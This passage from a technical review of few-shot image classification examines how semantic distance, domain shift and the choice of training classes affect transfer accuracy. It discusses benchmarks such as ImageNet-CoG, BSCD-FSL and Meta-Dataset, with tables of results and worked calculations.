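A comparison with a single random split is also imprecise when there are few target classes. With one example per class, accuracy was 57.1% on the standard miniImageNet split, which is also random, and 51.9% on a new random split by Arnold and Sha. The two splits differ slightly in their number of source classes, but most of the 5-point gap probably depends on which 20 classes were the targets. The gap is as large as the whole effect of the grouping on tieredImageNet, although tieredImageNet has far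 more target classes and should be less sensitive to which ones are chosen.

### Splits with a chosen amount of overlap

A random split and a split by group are only two points on a scale. Arnold and Sha wanted to set the distance themselves, and to do so for collections that have no hierarchy, such as photographs of faces. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a network on all the classes and average its features over the images of each class, so that every class becomes one point.
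2. Place two centres among the points, one for the source classes and one for the target classes. Each class gets a probability under each centre that depends on how far away it is.
3. Move the two centres to minimise the quantity J below.
4. Make the 60% of classes that belong most clearly to the source side the source classes, and deal the rest alternately into the target and validation sets.

J = −Σ log ½(p_source(y) + p_target(y)) + λ(D − R)²

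The sum runs over all classes y and is meant to put the centres where the classes are. D is a divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ, and R is the divergence the researcher wants. The weight λ, set to 1, controls how strictly D must match R. The network from step 1 is used only to make the split. A new network is then trained on the source classes alone.

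Accuracy on the target classes fell as the divergence rose in all five collections tested. On CIFAR100, accuracy with one example per class was 46.9% on the easy split (R = 0.04) and 35.4% on the hard split (R = 0.96), close to FC100's 36.6%. On miniImageNet the figures were 52.5% and 44.6%.

The method still does not separate distance from difficulty. Arnold and Sha explain that a target set is hardest when it is both far from the source classes and tightly clustered, and that raising R tends to produce both. Another of their experiments suggests that the clustering matters a good deal. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, drew 100 5-way tasks from each of four other photograph collections, and correlated the tasks' distances from the ImageNet classes with the network's accuracy on them.

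| Correlation with accuracy | Birds | Aircraft | Fungi | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the centres only | −0.50 | −0.08 | −0.17 | −0.33 |
| Divergence that also reflects the spread of the classes | −0.73 | −0.43 | −0.49 | −0.43 |

Distance between the centres predicted accuracy poorly, and for aircraft hardly at all. A measure that also includes the spread did better in every collection, but its squared correlations show that it accounts for only about half of the variation in accuracy among bird tasks and about a fifth to a quarter in the other three collections.

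Distance in a network's features also differs from distance in meaning. Trees of the ImageNet classes built from the features of three networks resembled one another much more than any of them resembled WordNet. "Traffic light" and "theatre" were neighbours, apparently because photographs of both contain a lot of red, while orangutans and macaques were far apart, probably because of their fur. A split by meaning can therefore be easier or harder for a network than it looks to a person.

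The paper's other main finding is that five steps of fine-tuning on the support set improve accuracy on the hardest splits. With five examples per class, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of ordinary pretraining by 18 points on CIFAR100, 9 on miniImageNet and 2 on tieredImageNet. MAML, which also changes its backbone for each task, lost accuracy a little more slowly than the other methods as the divergence rose. This is some support for the view that a learning procedure transfers, but on the hardest CIFAR100 split MAML reached 55.7%, compared with 71.0% for ordinary pretraining with fine-tuning. The paper gives no fine-tuning results for the easy splits, so the gains may reflect a general benefit of adaptation rather than one specific to distant classes.

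### Measuring distance on WordNet

All the splits so far are coarse. To measure distance class by class, researchers need a number for how closely two concepts are related. The most common choice in this literature is Lin similarity, which uses the WordNet hierarchy.

Each concept c has a probability p(c), which is the share of all concepts in the hierarchy that lie at or below it. The information content of the concept is IC(c) = −log p(c), so a narrow concept such as "tiger cat" has a high information content and the top concept, "entity", has none. The similarity of two concepts is

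Lin(a, b) = 2 · IC(s) / (IC(a) + IC(b))

where s is the lowest concept that lies above both a and b. The result is 1 for identical concepts and 0 for concepts whose only common ancestor is the top of the hierarchy.

Suppose a hierarchy has 1,000 concepts, with 20 of them under "feline", 150 under "carnivore" and 900 under "physical object". A concept with nothing below it has p = 1/1,000 and an information content of 6.91. Here is how three new classes compare with "tiger cat":

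| New class | Lowest shared concept | Its information content | Lin similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocelot | Feline | 3.91 | 0.57 |
| Coati | Carnivore | 1.90 | 0.27 |
| Anvil | Physical object | 0.11 | 0.02 |

For the ocelot, the calculation is 2 × 3.91 / (6.91 + 6.91) = 0.57.

Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, measure how far a new class is from a set of source classes by its highest similarity to any one of them. If the source classes include "hammer" and "tiger cat", the score for "anvil" is its similarity to "hammer", however far it is from "tiger cat". The rule ignores how many related source classes there are, so "ocelot" scores the same whether the source set contains one cat or thirteen.

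### Five levels of distance from ImageNet

Sariyildiz and colleagues used this score to build ImageNet-CoG, a test of semantic distance on photographs. Its source classes are the usual 1,000 from ImageNet, so researchers can test existing networks without retraining them. The target classes come from the full ImageNet, which has 21,841 concepts and over 14 million images, collected in the same way as the source images.

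They removed the 1,000 source classes and every concept above them in the hierarchy, such as "cat", which is above the source class "tiger cat". They also removed everything under "person", concepts with fewer than 782 images, concepts above another candidate in the hierarchy, and 70 that were offensive or too vague. They sorted the remaining 5,146 concepts by similarity to the source classes and divided them into five levels of 1,000, from nearest (level 1) to farthest (level 5), with small gaps between levels. Each level has about 1.1 million training images.

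The test freezes the backbone and trains a linear classifier on its features, separately for each level. The task is to choose among all 1,000 classes, so random guessing scores 0.1%. These are the results for a standard ResNet-50:

| Labelled images per class | Source classes | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 25.9% | 18.7% | 16.7% | 15.1% | 12.2% |
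| 4 | 64.2% | 42.4% | 33.8% | 30.7% | 29.1% | 23.4% |
| 16 | 71.0% | 53.2% | 45.6% | 42.0% | 40.4% | 33.8% |
| All | 75.8% | 67.9% | 63.1% | 59.0% | 58.1% | 52.0% |

The largest single drop, 19 points in the 1-shot case, is between the source classes and level 1. It is weak evidence about the effect of semantic distance, because the backbone trained on the labelled images of the source classes, with the same labels, and its features already cluster tightly around them.

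From level 1 to level 5, accuracy falls by about half with one image per class and by about a quarter with all the images. Semantic distance therefore hurts accuracy more when examples are few, at least in relative terms.

Sariyildiz and colleagues tested 31 networks, all released by 2021. With all the images, each network lost between 13 and 19 points of accuracy from level 1 to level 5, whatever its design or training method. The researchers report that accuracy fell at every step for every network, but in their tables one network, CLIP, rose from 63.5% on level 3 to 64.0% on level 4.

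### Are the distant levels simply harder?

The levels could differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to distance. Lin similarity gives many related classes exactly the same score. If the source set has no ferns, every fern species shares the same lowest common ancestor with its nearest source class, say "vascular plant". The fern species then fall in the same level or two adjacent ones, and the classifier has to tell them all apart. The number of related classes grouped together like this may vary from level to level.

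The way of measuring distance also affected the results. Sariyildiz and colleagues re-sorted nearly the same set of classes by the similarity of their written descriptions and cut the list into five levels. Accuracy fell less on the far levels than it did with the WordNet levels. They conclude that WordNet captures meaning better. An equally good explanation is that the WordNet levels contain more classes that look alike, and they note that the classes within those levels are harder to tell apart.

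A control compared the frozen features with the ResNet-50 fine-tuned on all the images of each level. The frozen features fell further behind the fine-tuned network at the more distant levels, so distance itself hurts performance, beyond any difference in how hard the levels are. The control probably understates this effect, because the fine-tuned network also started from weights learned on the source classes.

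CLIP allows a rough estimate of how much of the loss is due to difficulty. It has the same kind of backbone, a ResNet-50, but it learned to match web images with their captions, from about 400 times as much data as ImageNet, and its training did not single out the 1,000 ImageNet classes. With one image per class, it scored 22.9% on those classes and 22.7% on level 1, while the ordinary ResNet-50 dropped from 45.0% to 25.9%. If distance from ImageNet has little effect on CLIP, its loss from level 1 to level 5 mostly reflects how much harder the classes become, and the extra loss of the ordinary ResNet-50 estimates the effect of distance.

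| Labelled images per class | ResNet-50, loss from level 1 to 5 | CLIP, loss from level 1 to 5 | Extra loss of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7 points | 6.8 points | 6.9 points |
| 4 | 19.0 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| 16 | 19.4 | 12.2 | 7.2 |
| 128 | 17.5 | 12.9 | 4.6 |
| All | 15.9 | 13.1 | 2.8 |

On this estimate, distance accounts for about half of the loss with one image per class and less than a fifth with all the images. The comparison is fair in that the two networks start from similar accuracies on level 1, but nobody knows how often each class appears in CLIP's web data. If the level 5 classes are rare there, some of CLIP's loss also comes from distance, and the estimate of distance's share is too low.

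DINO, another ResNet-50, trained on the same ImageNet photographs as the ordinary network but without their labels. It lost 7.2 points with one image per class and 13.5 with all the images, almost the same as CLIP. The ordinary ResNet-50 therefore seems to have lost more because it learned the source labels, which rewards only features that separate the source classes.

### How to separate distance from difficulty

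Yosinski and colleagues measured a loss of 17 points with plenty of target images, while the CLIP comparison suggests about 3. The two figures are compatible because the source sets were very different. A network trained only on man-made things has seen no animals or plants, whereas the 1,000 ImageNet classes include animals, tools, vehicles, food and landscapes. Even a level 5 class is probably loosely related to one of them. The loss from semantic distance therefore depends on how broad the source set is, and a broad one keeps it fairly small when there are many labelled images.

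For a few-shot task with a broad source set, the evidence suggests that distance and difficulty matter about equally. I would not put much weight on the exact proportion, because the two can make each other worse.

Suppose that in the dogs test, a network whose source classes include other breeds scores 90% on mixed tasks and 80% on tasks made up of five breeds, while a network trained on no dogs scores 85% and 60%. The total loss is 30 points, from 90% to 60%. Removing dogs from the source classes lowers accuracy by 5 points if it is done before the task is made harder and by 20 points if it is done after, so no single percentage describes how much of the loss is due to semantic distance. This pattern is plausible, since a network needs special features to tell breeds apart and has little reason to learn them from photographs of other things.

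An experiment can measure all four numbers with only two pretrained networks. One would train on 500 ImageNet classes that include 59 of the 118 breeds, and the other on 500 classes without any dogs, with the same number of images. The experiment would then test both networks on the same two sets of tasks. Each task in the first set would consist of five breeds from the other 59, and each task in the second would mix those breeds with other classes that neither network has trained on. Any difference between the networks on the same tasks would be due to distance, and any difference between the two sets of tasks for the same network would be due to difficulty. Repeating the tests with 1, 5 and several hundred images per class would show whether the accuracy lost to distance shrinks with more examples, as the CLIP comparison suggests.

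The experiment requires full control over the source classes. It would not work with a backbone pretrained on web images, because no one could be sure that those images included no dogs.

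## What happens when the kind of image changes as well

A hospital's five labelled X-rays of each of several rare conditions differ from ImageNet in two ways: the classes are far in meaning from ImageNet's, and the images look very different from ordinary photographs. Most experiments on this setting compared methods, so they are better evidence of which methods still work well than of whether the new classes or the new kind of image reduces accuracy more.

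### From everyday photographs to birds

Chen and colleagues trained their six methods on miniImageNet and tested them on 5-way 5-shot tasks with 50 bird species from CUB, using an 18-layer ResNet.

| Method | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|
| Baseline (ordinary training, new output layer) | 65.6% |
| Baseline++ | 62.0% |
| Prototypical Networks | 62.0% |
| Relation Networks | 57.7% |
| Matching Networks | 53.1% |
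| MAML | 51.3% |

Chen and colleagues think the episodic methods fell behind because they adapt too little to the support set. Baseline trains its new output layer for 100 updates, whereas MAML makes only a few updates and the other episodic methods make none. When Chen and colleagues trained a new output layer on the Matching Networks features and let MAML run for 100 updates, both became markedly more accurate, especially on the birds. Some of the gap therefore came from too little adaptation, not poor features. Baseline++ may have done worse than Baseline because its tighter clusters leave less room to adapt.

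The kind of image changes only slightly here, since both collections contain colour photographs and miniImageNet includes some birds. But the tasks are also more fine-grained, which lowers accuracy however much the images differ.

### Crops, satellites, skin and X-rays

In *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, Guo, Codella and colleagues (2019) built the BSCD-FSL benchmark from images that are less like everyday photographs, and ordered its four target collections by three properties.

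| Target | Task | Perspective | Natural scenes | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CropDiseases | Name the disease on a leaf | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EuroSAT | Name the land use in a satellite image | No | Yes | Yes |
| ISIC2018 | Classify a skin lesion | No | No | Yes |
| ChestX | Diagnose a chest X-ray | No | No | No |

The ordering mixes domain shift with semantic distance, because perspective and colour describe how the images look, while the middle property describes what they show.

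Every method used a 10-layer ResNet trained on miniImageNet. These are some of the results on 5-way 5-shot tasks, averaged over 600 episodes:

| Method | CropDiseases | EuroSAT | ISIC2018 | ChestX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, frozen | 69.7% | 58.0% | 37.9% | 21.8% |
| Matching Networks | 66.4% | 64.5% | 36.7% | 22.4% |
| Prototypical Networks | 79.7% | 73.3% | 39.6% | 24.1% |
| Ordinary training, frozen | 87.5% | 75.7% | 43.6% | 25.4% |
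| Ordinary training, all layers fine-tuned | 89.3% | 79.1% | 48.1% | 26.0% |

Guo and colleagues report that episodic methods trailed simple fine-tuning by 12.8 points on average, but the weakest methods account for much of that gap. Across all four targets, with 5, 20 and 50 examples per class, Prototypical Networks averaged 59.8% and fine-tuning 67.2%, a gap of about 7.5 points. Matching Networks averaged 50.2%, below the 54.0% average of a network with random weights. The accuracy of Matching Networks on crop diseases fell from 76% with 20 examples per class to 59% with 50. More labelled images should not lower accuracy, so something probably went wrong in training.

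In the 5-shot tests, ordinary training with frozen features beat every episodic method on all four targets, which contradicts the view that a learning procedure transfers. Feature-wise transformation, a method designed for new domains, had helped when source and target were both photographs, but here it lowered the average accuracy of Prototypical Networks by 3 points.

The results only partly support the view that general features are enough. Fine-tuning added 9 points on skin lesions with 50 examples per class, and nothing on chest X-rays. Guo and colleagues also measured how much each layer's weights changed during fine-tuning, relative to their size, and the first layer changed most on every target. In experiments by Yosinski and colleagues, by contrast, the first two layers had transferred almost perfectly between two sets of photographs. A change in the kind of image seems to affect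 even the simplest features, although Guo and colleagues did not make the same measurement on a photographic target.

Accuracy fell from CropDiseases to ChestX for most methods, which Guo and colleagues take as support for their ordering. But the network with random weights shows the same decline, and its accuracy can't depend on distance from ImageNet because it learned nothing from it. The later targets are harder. The bird tasks support the same conclusion, since accuracy on them was 65.6%, well below the 75.7% on satellite images, even though birds are much closer to miniImageNet and Chen and colleagues used a deeper network.

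The gain from pretraining is a somewhat better measure of how far the new images are from the pretraining images. Frozen features from miniImageNet beat random weights by 18 points on both crop diseases and satellite images, 6 on skin lesions and 4 on X-rays. This is consistent with pretraining helping less as the images become more different, but any pretraining also has less room to help when the task is very hard.

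Episodic methods do better in some other tests. In the cross-domain tests of *Meta-Album* (2023), Prototypical Networks averaged 46.7% and fine-tuning 46.2% on six animal collections with 10 examples per class. *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Meta Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that combining episodic training with fine-tuning helped most on targets close to miniImageNet, while plain fine-tuning was most effective on distant ones such as ChestX. These results suggest that an episodic method's disadvantage grows with distance from the source, which is the opposite of what a transferable procedure should show.

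### Collections that Meta-Dataset leaves out of training

Meta-Dataset tests transfer to new collections by reserving two of its ten, traffic signs and the everyday scenes of MSCOCO, for testing. Triantafillou and colleagues split the classes in each of the other eight, with about 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing. Later researchers added three more unseen collections, which *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021) lists as MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

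The episodes are less uniform than the usual 5-way 5-shot tasks. For most collections, each episode has a random number of classes from 5 to 50. The query set has the same number of images for every class, at most ten. The support set is unbalanced. Each class gets at least one example, but common classes in a collection usually get more than rare ones. All classes in an episode come from the same collection, so a network can't score well just by telling drawings from photographs.

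A collection counts as "unseen" here if it supplied no training images, even if its images resemble those used in training. CIFAR-10, for example, contains dogs and ships, as does ImageNet. The traffic signs are a better test of a new kind of image. Extra source data helped little with them, whether it came from the other seven collections or from more photographs. In *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark*, Big Transfer did better on them after pretraining on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs than after pretraining on 13 million or 300 million images.

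The effect of pretraining on related classes is clearest on photographs. Dumoulin and colleagues removed every class related to aircraft, birds or fungi from the 300 million images, about 3% of the data, and pretrained a 50-layer Big Transfer model on the rest. Accuracy on aircraft and birds dropped sharply, whereas removing only the images that also appeared in the test collections had a negligible effect. The drop therefore came mainly from the missing classes, and the remaining images did not make up for them.

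### Soft labels from irrelevant classes

A hospital may have few diagnosed X-rays but thousands of undiagnosed ones. Phoo and Hariharan, in *Self-training for Few-shot Transfer Across Extreme Task Differences*, use such images to adapt the backbone before any labelled target image arrives. Their method, STARTUP, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, the teacher, on the source classes.
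2. Run the teacher on the unlabelled target images and keep its full list of class probabilities for each one. These lists are the soft labels.
3. Train a second network, the student, on the source images with their true labels and on the target images with their soft labels. The student starts from the teacher's backbone and a new output layer.
4. Freeze the student's backbone and fit a linear classifier to the support set.

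In step 3 the student minimises the sum of three losses:

average CE(student(x), y) over source images + average KL(student(x), teacher(x)) over target images + SimCLR loss on target images

CE is the ordinary classification loss. KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. SimCLR is a self-supervised method that trains a network to produce similar features for two altered copies of an image and different features for other images.

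A teacher trained on miniImageNet has no class for a diseased leaf, so its soft labels describe the leaf incorrectly. It might give a leaf with brown spots a probability of 40% for "coral reef" and 25% for "ladybug". Another leaf with the same disease will probably get similar probabilities, while a leaf with white mould gets different ones. Training the student to reproduce these probabilities therefore gives the spotted leaves similar features. SimCLR alone pushes two leaves with the same disease apart, because it treats every image as its own class.

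Phoo and Hariharan checked this explanation by assigning each target image to the teacher's most probable class and comparing these groups with the true classes. Their measure, adjusted mutual information, is 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. A teacher trained on full ImageNet scored 0.31 on EuroSAT, 0.30 on CropDiseases, 0.04 on ISIC2018 and 0.01 on ChestX. Because the extra images might only add useful noise, they also tested whether any unlabelled images would work. A student trained on unlabelled satellite images did worse on crop diseases than plain transfer from ImageNet.

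With a miniImageNet teacher, STARTUP raised 1-shot accuracy by an average of 2.9 points over plain transfer, with gains of almost 6 points on crop diseases, 2 on skin lesions and 0.4 on chest X-rays. The gain was large where the teacher's groups matched the true classes, which fits the explanation. With the ImageNet teacher, soft labels alone added only 0.3 points on 5-shot skin lesions, and the SimCLR loss added a further 1.8. STARTUP made no difference on new classes from miniImageNet itself, where the features already suited the images.

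The unlabelled images were a random 20% of each target collection, so the student had seen thousands of pictures of the target classes without their names. A hospital with an archive of X-rays could train a model this way, but someone with only the support set could not.

### Domain similarity and few-shot difficulty

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning Based on Domain Similarity and Few-Shot Difficulty*, asked whether the source classes are needed at all once unlabelled target images are available. They compared supervised pretraining on source photographs with self-supervised pretraining on the same 20% of the target collection. These are their results for a 10-layer ResNet with frozen features on 5-way 5-shot tasks, where SimCLR and BYOL are two self-supervised methods:

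| Target | Supervised, miniImageNet | SimCLR, target images | BYOL, target images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CropDiseases | 91.5% | 97.2% | 94.5% |
| EuroSAT | 82.7% | 92.4% | 86.6% |
| ISIC2018 | 41.8% | 46.8% | 46.0% |
| ChestX | 26.3% | 25.6% | 27.7% |

Supervised pretraining of an 18-layer network on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet gained only 1 to 2 points on the first three targets and lost a little on the last. About 8,000 unlabelled leaf photographs helped more on crop diseases than all of ImageNet with its labels.

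Phoo and Hariharan, who proposed STARTUP, had found the opposite for SimCLR. It reached only 59% on the 5-shot satellite tasks, against 80% for plain transfer. The heavier image alterations used by Oh and colleagues explain part of the difference, but they reached 86% even with milder ones. Phoo and Hariharan had no validation data for tuning and left SimCLR's temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it separates similar images, at 1, which may have made their baseline too weak.

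Oh and colleagues then tried to predict which kind of pretraining wins, using two measures. Domain similarity compares the source and target collections:

similarity = exp(−0.01 × EMD)

The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the smallest total, over all ways of turning one distribution into another, of the weight moved times the distance it moves. Each class is a single point, the average of its features from a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, weighted by the class's share of the images. Suppose the source has classes A and B, the target has classes C and D, and each class holds half of its collection. The distances are 10 from A to C, 30 from A to D, and 20 from B to either. Matching A with C and B with D gives ½ × 10 + ½ × 20 = 15, while the other pairing gives 25. The EMD is therefore 15, and the similarity is exp(−0.01 × 15) = 0.86.

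Few-shot difficulty depends on the target alone:

difficulty = exp(−0.01 × accuracy)

The accuracy, in percent, is that of a network pretrained with labels on 20% of the target collection and tested on 5-way 5-shot tasks from the rest. Chance accuracy, 20%, gives a difficulty of 0.82, and perfect accuracy gives 0.37. Because the pretraining images come from the target collection, neither a new kind of image nor new classes can explain a low accuracy.

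| Measure, with ImageNet as the source | Order of the eight targets, highest first |
|---|---|
| Similarity | Places (scenes), CUB (birds), Cars, Plantae (plants), EuroSAT, CropDiseases, ISIC2018, ChestX |
| Difficulty | ChestX, ISIC2018, CUB, Cars, Plantae, Places, EuroSAT, CropDiseases |

Satellite images turn out to be closer to ImageNet than leaf images are, the reverse of the order that Guo and colleagues chose by inspection. The two least similar targets are also the two hardest, so the fall in accuracy on BSCD-FSL cannot be attributed to distance alone.

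Oh and colleagues computed the share of the supervised network's errors that self-supervised pretraining removes. On the four targets with low similarity to ImageNet, self-supervised pretraining was better or about equal, and its advantage grew as the target became easier. On the four similar targets, the result depended on difficulty. Self-supervised pretraining was ahead on Places, which is easy, and far behind on birds, which are hard. On the 5-shot bird tasks, the supervised ImageNet network scored 83.9%, while the self-supervised one made 3.3 times as many errors, for an accuracy of about 47%. Bird species are hard to tell apart without labels, and the supervised network had learned from ImageNet's labelled birds.

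The rule is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. Oh and colleagues derived it from the same eight targets whose results it explains, and they chose the self-supervised method for each target based on the results on that target. They measure similarity in the features of an ImageNet network, so their measure reflects both appearance and meaning.

Supervised and self-supervised pretraining can often be combined. Using both losses in one training run gave 29.6% accuracy on ChestX, against 25.5% for supervised and 28.4% for self-supervised pretraining alone. Training on ImageNet first and then on the unlabelled target images generally did better than starting from the target images, especially when the targets were similar to ImageNet.

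These results fit best with the view that most of the benefit comes from similar training data. They also fit Galan-Cuenca and colleagues' finding that the benefit of out-of-domain pretraining depends strongly on how well the source matches the target.

### The same targets with backbones of 2026

All the scores above come from small networks. Researchers now usually start from a model trained on web data and fine-tune it on the support set, with no separate source collection. Three papers from 2026 report results for CLIP with a vision transformer on BSCD-FSL. The table compares these results with those from fine-tuning a small ResNet on 5-way 5-shot tasks.

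| Backbone and method | CropDiseases | EuroSAT | ISIC2018 | ChestX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10 from miniImageNet, fine-tuned (Guo and colleagues) | 89.3% | 79.1% | 48.1% | 26.0% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 96.2% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| CLIP, with changes to how two layers distribute attention | 97.4% | 93.5% | 56.7% | 26.1% |
| CLIP, with *Reclaiming Lost Text Layers* | 97.2% | 94.6% | 56.2% | 26.4% |

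The two middle rows come from *Addressing Exacerbated Attention Sink for Source-Free Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) and the last from *Reclaiming Lost Text Layers for Source-Free Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026). In *Reviving In-domain Fine-tuning Methods for Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning*, Zhao and Li (2026) report similar figures, averaging 68.0% over the four targets. With one example per class, their average is 57.6%, and the results range from 85.1% on crop diseases to 23.7% on chest X-rays. Their best method builds on LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

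Web pretraining has nearly solved the leaf and satellite tasks at five examples per class. It has helped moderately on skin lesions and hardly at all on chest X-rays, where the best of these scores is only 6 points above guessing. Oh and colleagues scored higher on chest X-rays in 2022, reaching 29.6% with an 18-layer ResNet and unlabelled X-rays, but the comparison is approximate because they tested on the remaining 80% of the collection.

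Larger general-purpose backbones show a similar weakness on some medical images. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) tested DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, with frozen features and plentiful labels. It performed much worse on pathology slides than models trained on such slides, and its larger versions were not consistently better.

Distance alone doesn't explain the low X-ray scores, because ChestX was also the hardest target when the pretraining images were X-rays. With 50 examples per class, the small ResNet reached about 36%. Five examples may be too few to distinguish diagnoses that look so alike, whatever the backbone.

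### Separating appearance from meaning

None of these experiments establishes whether domain shift or semantic distance does more damage. Indirect evidence suggests that the kind of image is the larger obstacle for satellite images and pictures of leaves, where a much broader range of source classes improved results by 1 to 2 points and unlabelled target images improved them by 6 to 10. But the unlabelled images also showed the network the target classes, so part of their benefit may come from reducing semantic distance. For photographs of aircraft and birds, the lack of related source classes clearly matters.

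A cleaner test would keep the target tasks fixed, so that their difficulty could not vary, and change only the source. The target could be drawings of twenty bird species, with four equally large source sets:

| Source set | What changes |
|---|---|
| Drawings of other birds | Neither appearance nor meaning, apart from the new species |
| Drawings of vehicles | Meaning |
| Photographs of other birds | Appearance |
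| Photographs of vehicles | Both |

If pretraining on photographs of birds worked less well for the target drawings than pretraining on drawings of vehicles, appearance would be the greater obstacle for that target. The fourth set would show whether the losses from changing appearance and changing classes add up or make each other worse. Researchers would need to run each method with and without fine-tuning, since fine-tuning on the support set may correct one kind of loss more easily than the other.

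The unlabelled images need a similar control. EuroSAT has ten kinds of land use, so a researcher could pretrain without labels on images of five of them and draw the few-shot tasks from the other five. If accuracy stayed close to SimCLR's 92%, measured on the same five-class tasks, the original network would have gained mainly from learning what satellite images look like. A large drop would mean that it had been learning the target classes themselves from their unlabelled images.

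## Which training classes to choose, and how many images of each

A team that collects its own source images usually has a fixed budget for labels. With the same budget, it could label 64 classes with 600 images each, as in miniImageNet, or 1,280 classes with 30 each. It could also choose classes close to the expected targets or as varied as possible. Sbai, Couprie and Aubry (2020), in *Impact of base dataset design on few-shot image classification*, varied these choices one at a time and kept the few-shot method the same.

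### From 64 source classes to 6,000

Their source sets came from a pool of the 6,000 largest classes in the full ImageNet after excluding the 1,000 classes of the standard version, which include all of miniImageNet. The pool has 7.1 million images, with at least 900 per class, and they shrank each image to 84 by 84 pixels. For tests on bird species, they also removed the 296 classes containing the closest matches to the test photographs, which left 5,704.

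They trained an ordinary classifier much like Chen and colleagues' Baseline++, then froze the backbone and assigned each query image to the class whose support images it resembled most on average. These are their results on 5-way tasks for a 28-layer wide residual network:

| Source set | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot | Birds, 1-shot | Birds, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own source classes | 61.62% | 78.95% | 76.73% | 90.32% |
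| 64 random classes from the pool, 600 images each | 58.49% | 75.48% | 41.62% | 58.03% |
| The whole pool | 85.40% | 96.91% | 73.51% | 90.89% |

On miniImageNet, training on 64 random classes gave 5-shot accuracy 3.5 points lower than training on the same number of images from the benchmark's own 64 classes. The gap was between 2 and 4 points for every network and method tested. The proposed explanation is that the benchmark's source classes resemble its target classes.

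The loss was far larger on birds, where replacing 100 bird species with 64 random classes lowered 5-shot accuracy by 32 points, although the random set had 38,400 photographs and the bird set only 5,885. Training on the whole pool made up for the missing birds in the 5-shot case and came within about 3 points in the 1-shot case, but the pool had more than 1,100 images for each photograph in the bird set. A few birds may have remained in the pool, since the filter would miss a bird class that no test photograph matched.

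The 18-point gain on miniImageNet from using the whole pool has several causes. The network trained on 186 times as many images from 94 times as many classes, and those classes were more likely to include one closely related to each test class. Unlike Sariyildiz and colleagues, Sbai and colleagues do not describe removing broader concepts that contain a test class.

The gain also depended on the network and the method. A small four-layer network gained 8.6 points from the whole pool, and Prototypical Networks with the wide backbone gained 11.5. On birds, Prototypical Networks were 2.5 points behind the ordinary classifier with the benchmark's source classes and 22 points behind with the whole pool.

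### Near and far classes

Sbai and colleagues then ranked the pool by distance from the miniImageNet test classes and trained on the nearest classes, the farthest or a random selection, with 900 images of each. They measured distance in three ways:

- with "oracle" features, from a network trained on the labels of the whole pool, which nobody would have in practice
- with features from MoCo, a self-supervised method
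- on the WordNet hierarchy

Under all three measures, the nearest classes gave the best accuracy and the farthest gave the worst. Oracle features produced the largest differences. For Prototypical Networks, Matching Networks and small backbones, accuracy peaked before the largest number of classes, which suggests that adding more distant classes eventually lowers accuracy.

MoCo and WordNet can also find the related classes, and neither needs labelled source images to do so. But the rankings relied on knowing the test classes, and someone with a few-shot problem may have only one or five images of each.

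### The same number of images, divided differently

Sbai and colleagues next fixed the total at 38,400 images, the size of miniImageNet's source set, and varied the number of randomly chosen classes. Accuracy on miniImageNet was highest with about 384 classes of 100 images each, roughly 5 points higher than with 64 classes of 600. On birds, accuracy was highest with even more classes and very few images of each. Prototypical Networks and Matching Networks reached their highest accuracy on miniImageNet with as few as 30 images from each of 1,280 classes.

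The theory of Galanti and colleagues, in which one error shrinks with more source classes and another with more images per class, suggests why there should be a best division. With C classes and a total of B images, each class has B/C images, and the sum of the two errors is

a/√C + b·√(C/B)

where a and b are constants. The sum is smallest when C = (a/b)·√B. The observed best of 384 classes for 38,400 images would mean that a is about twice b. If that ratio held everywhere, a budget of 500,000 images would call for about 1,400 classes. On a separate benchmark with larger ImageNet images and 250-way tasks, however, Sbai and colleagues found that with 500,000 images the best number of classes might exceed all 6,000 in their pool. The formula explains why a best division exists but doesn't predict where it lies for a new target.

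*Scaling Laws for the Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-trained Image Classifiers* (2021) also kept the amount of data fixed and varied the number of classes, testing on 5-way 5-shot tasks. More ImageNet classes helped, but the gains levelled off after about 200. More classes of fungi or handwritten characters did not help on average, although each of those collections has over 1,000 source classes. Extra classes seem to help more when they come from a varied collection.

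In the extreme case, every source class has a single example. Mar and Liu (2022), in *Constrained Few-Shot Learning*, tested this on text by treating each of up to 8,088 Wikipedia pages as its own class. Ordinary classification training of the language model BERT gave 76.2% on 5-shot tasks with 14 topics, and a loss designed for this setting gave 90.2%. BERT had already learned from a large body of text, so these results do not show that one example per class is enough to train a backbone from scratch.

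### Relabelling the same images

Spreading the same number of images over more classes widens the range of objects they cover and requires the network to learn finer distinctions. To separate these effects, Sbai and colleagues kept the images fixed and changed only their labels. They made smaller classes by repeatedly splitting each class in half along the direction in which its features varied most, and larger ones by merging pairs of classes with the closest average features.

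Their miniImageNet experiments began with 96, 384 or 1,536 classes, always with 38,400 images in total:

| Starting point | Splitting classes | Merging classes |
|---|---|---|
| 96 classes, 400 images each | Raised accuracy | Lowered it |
| 384 classes, 100 images each | Lowered it | Lowered it |
| 1,536 classes, 25 images each | Lowered it | Raised accuracy |

The number of classes therefore matters even when the images stay the same. Splitting classes helped Prototypical Networks and Matching Networks, which work better with smaller classes, from all three starting points. On the larger ImageNet benchmark, with 389 source classes and about 497,000 images, splitting each class into eight raised 5-shot accuracy from 78.2% to 80.3%.

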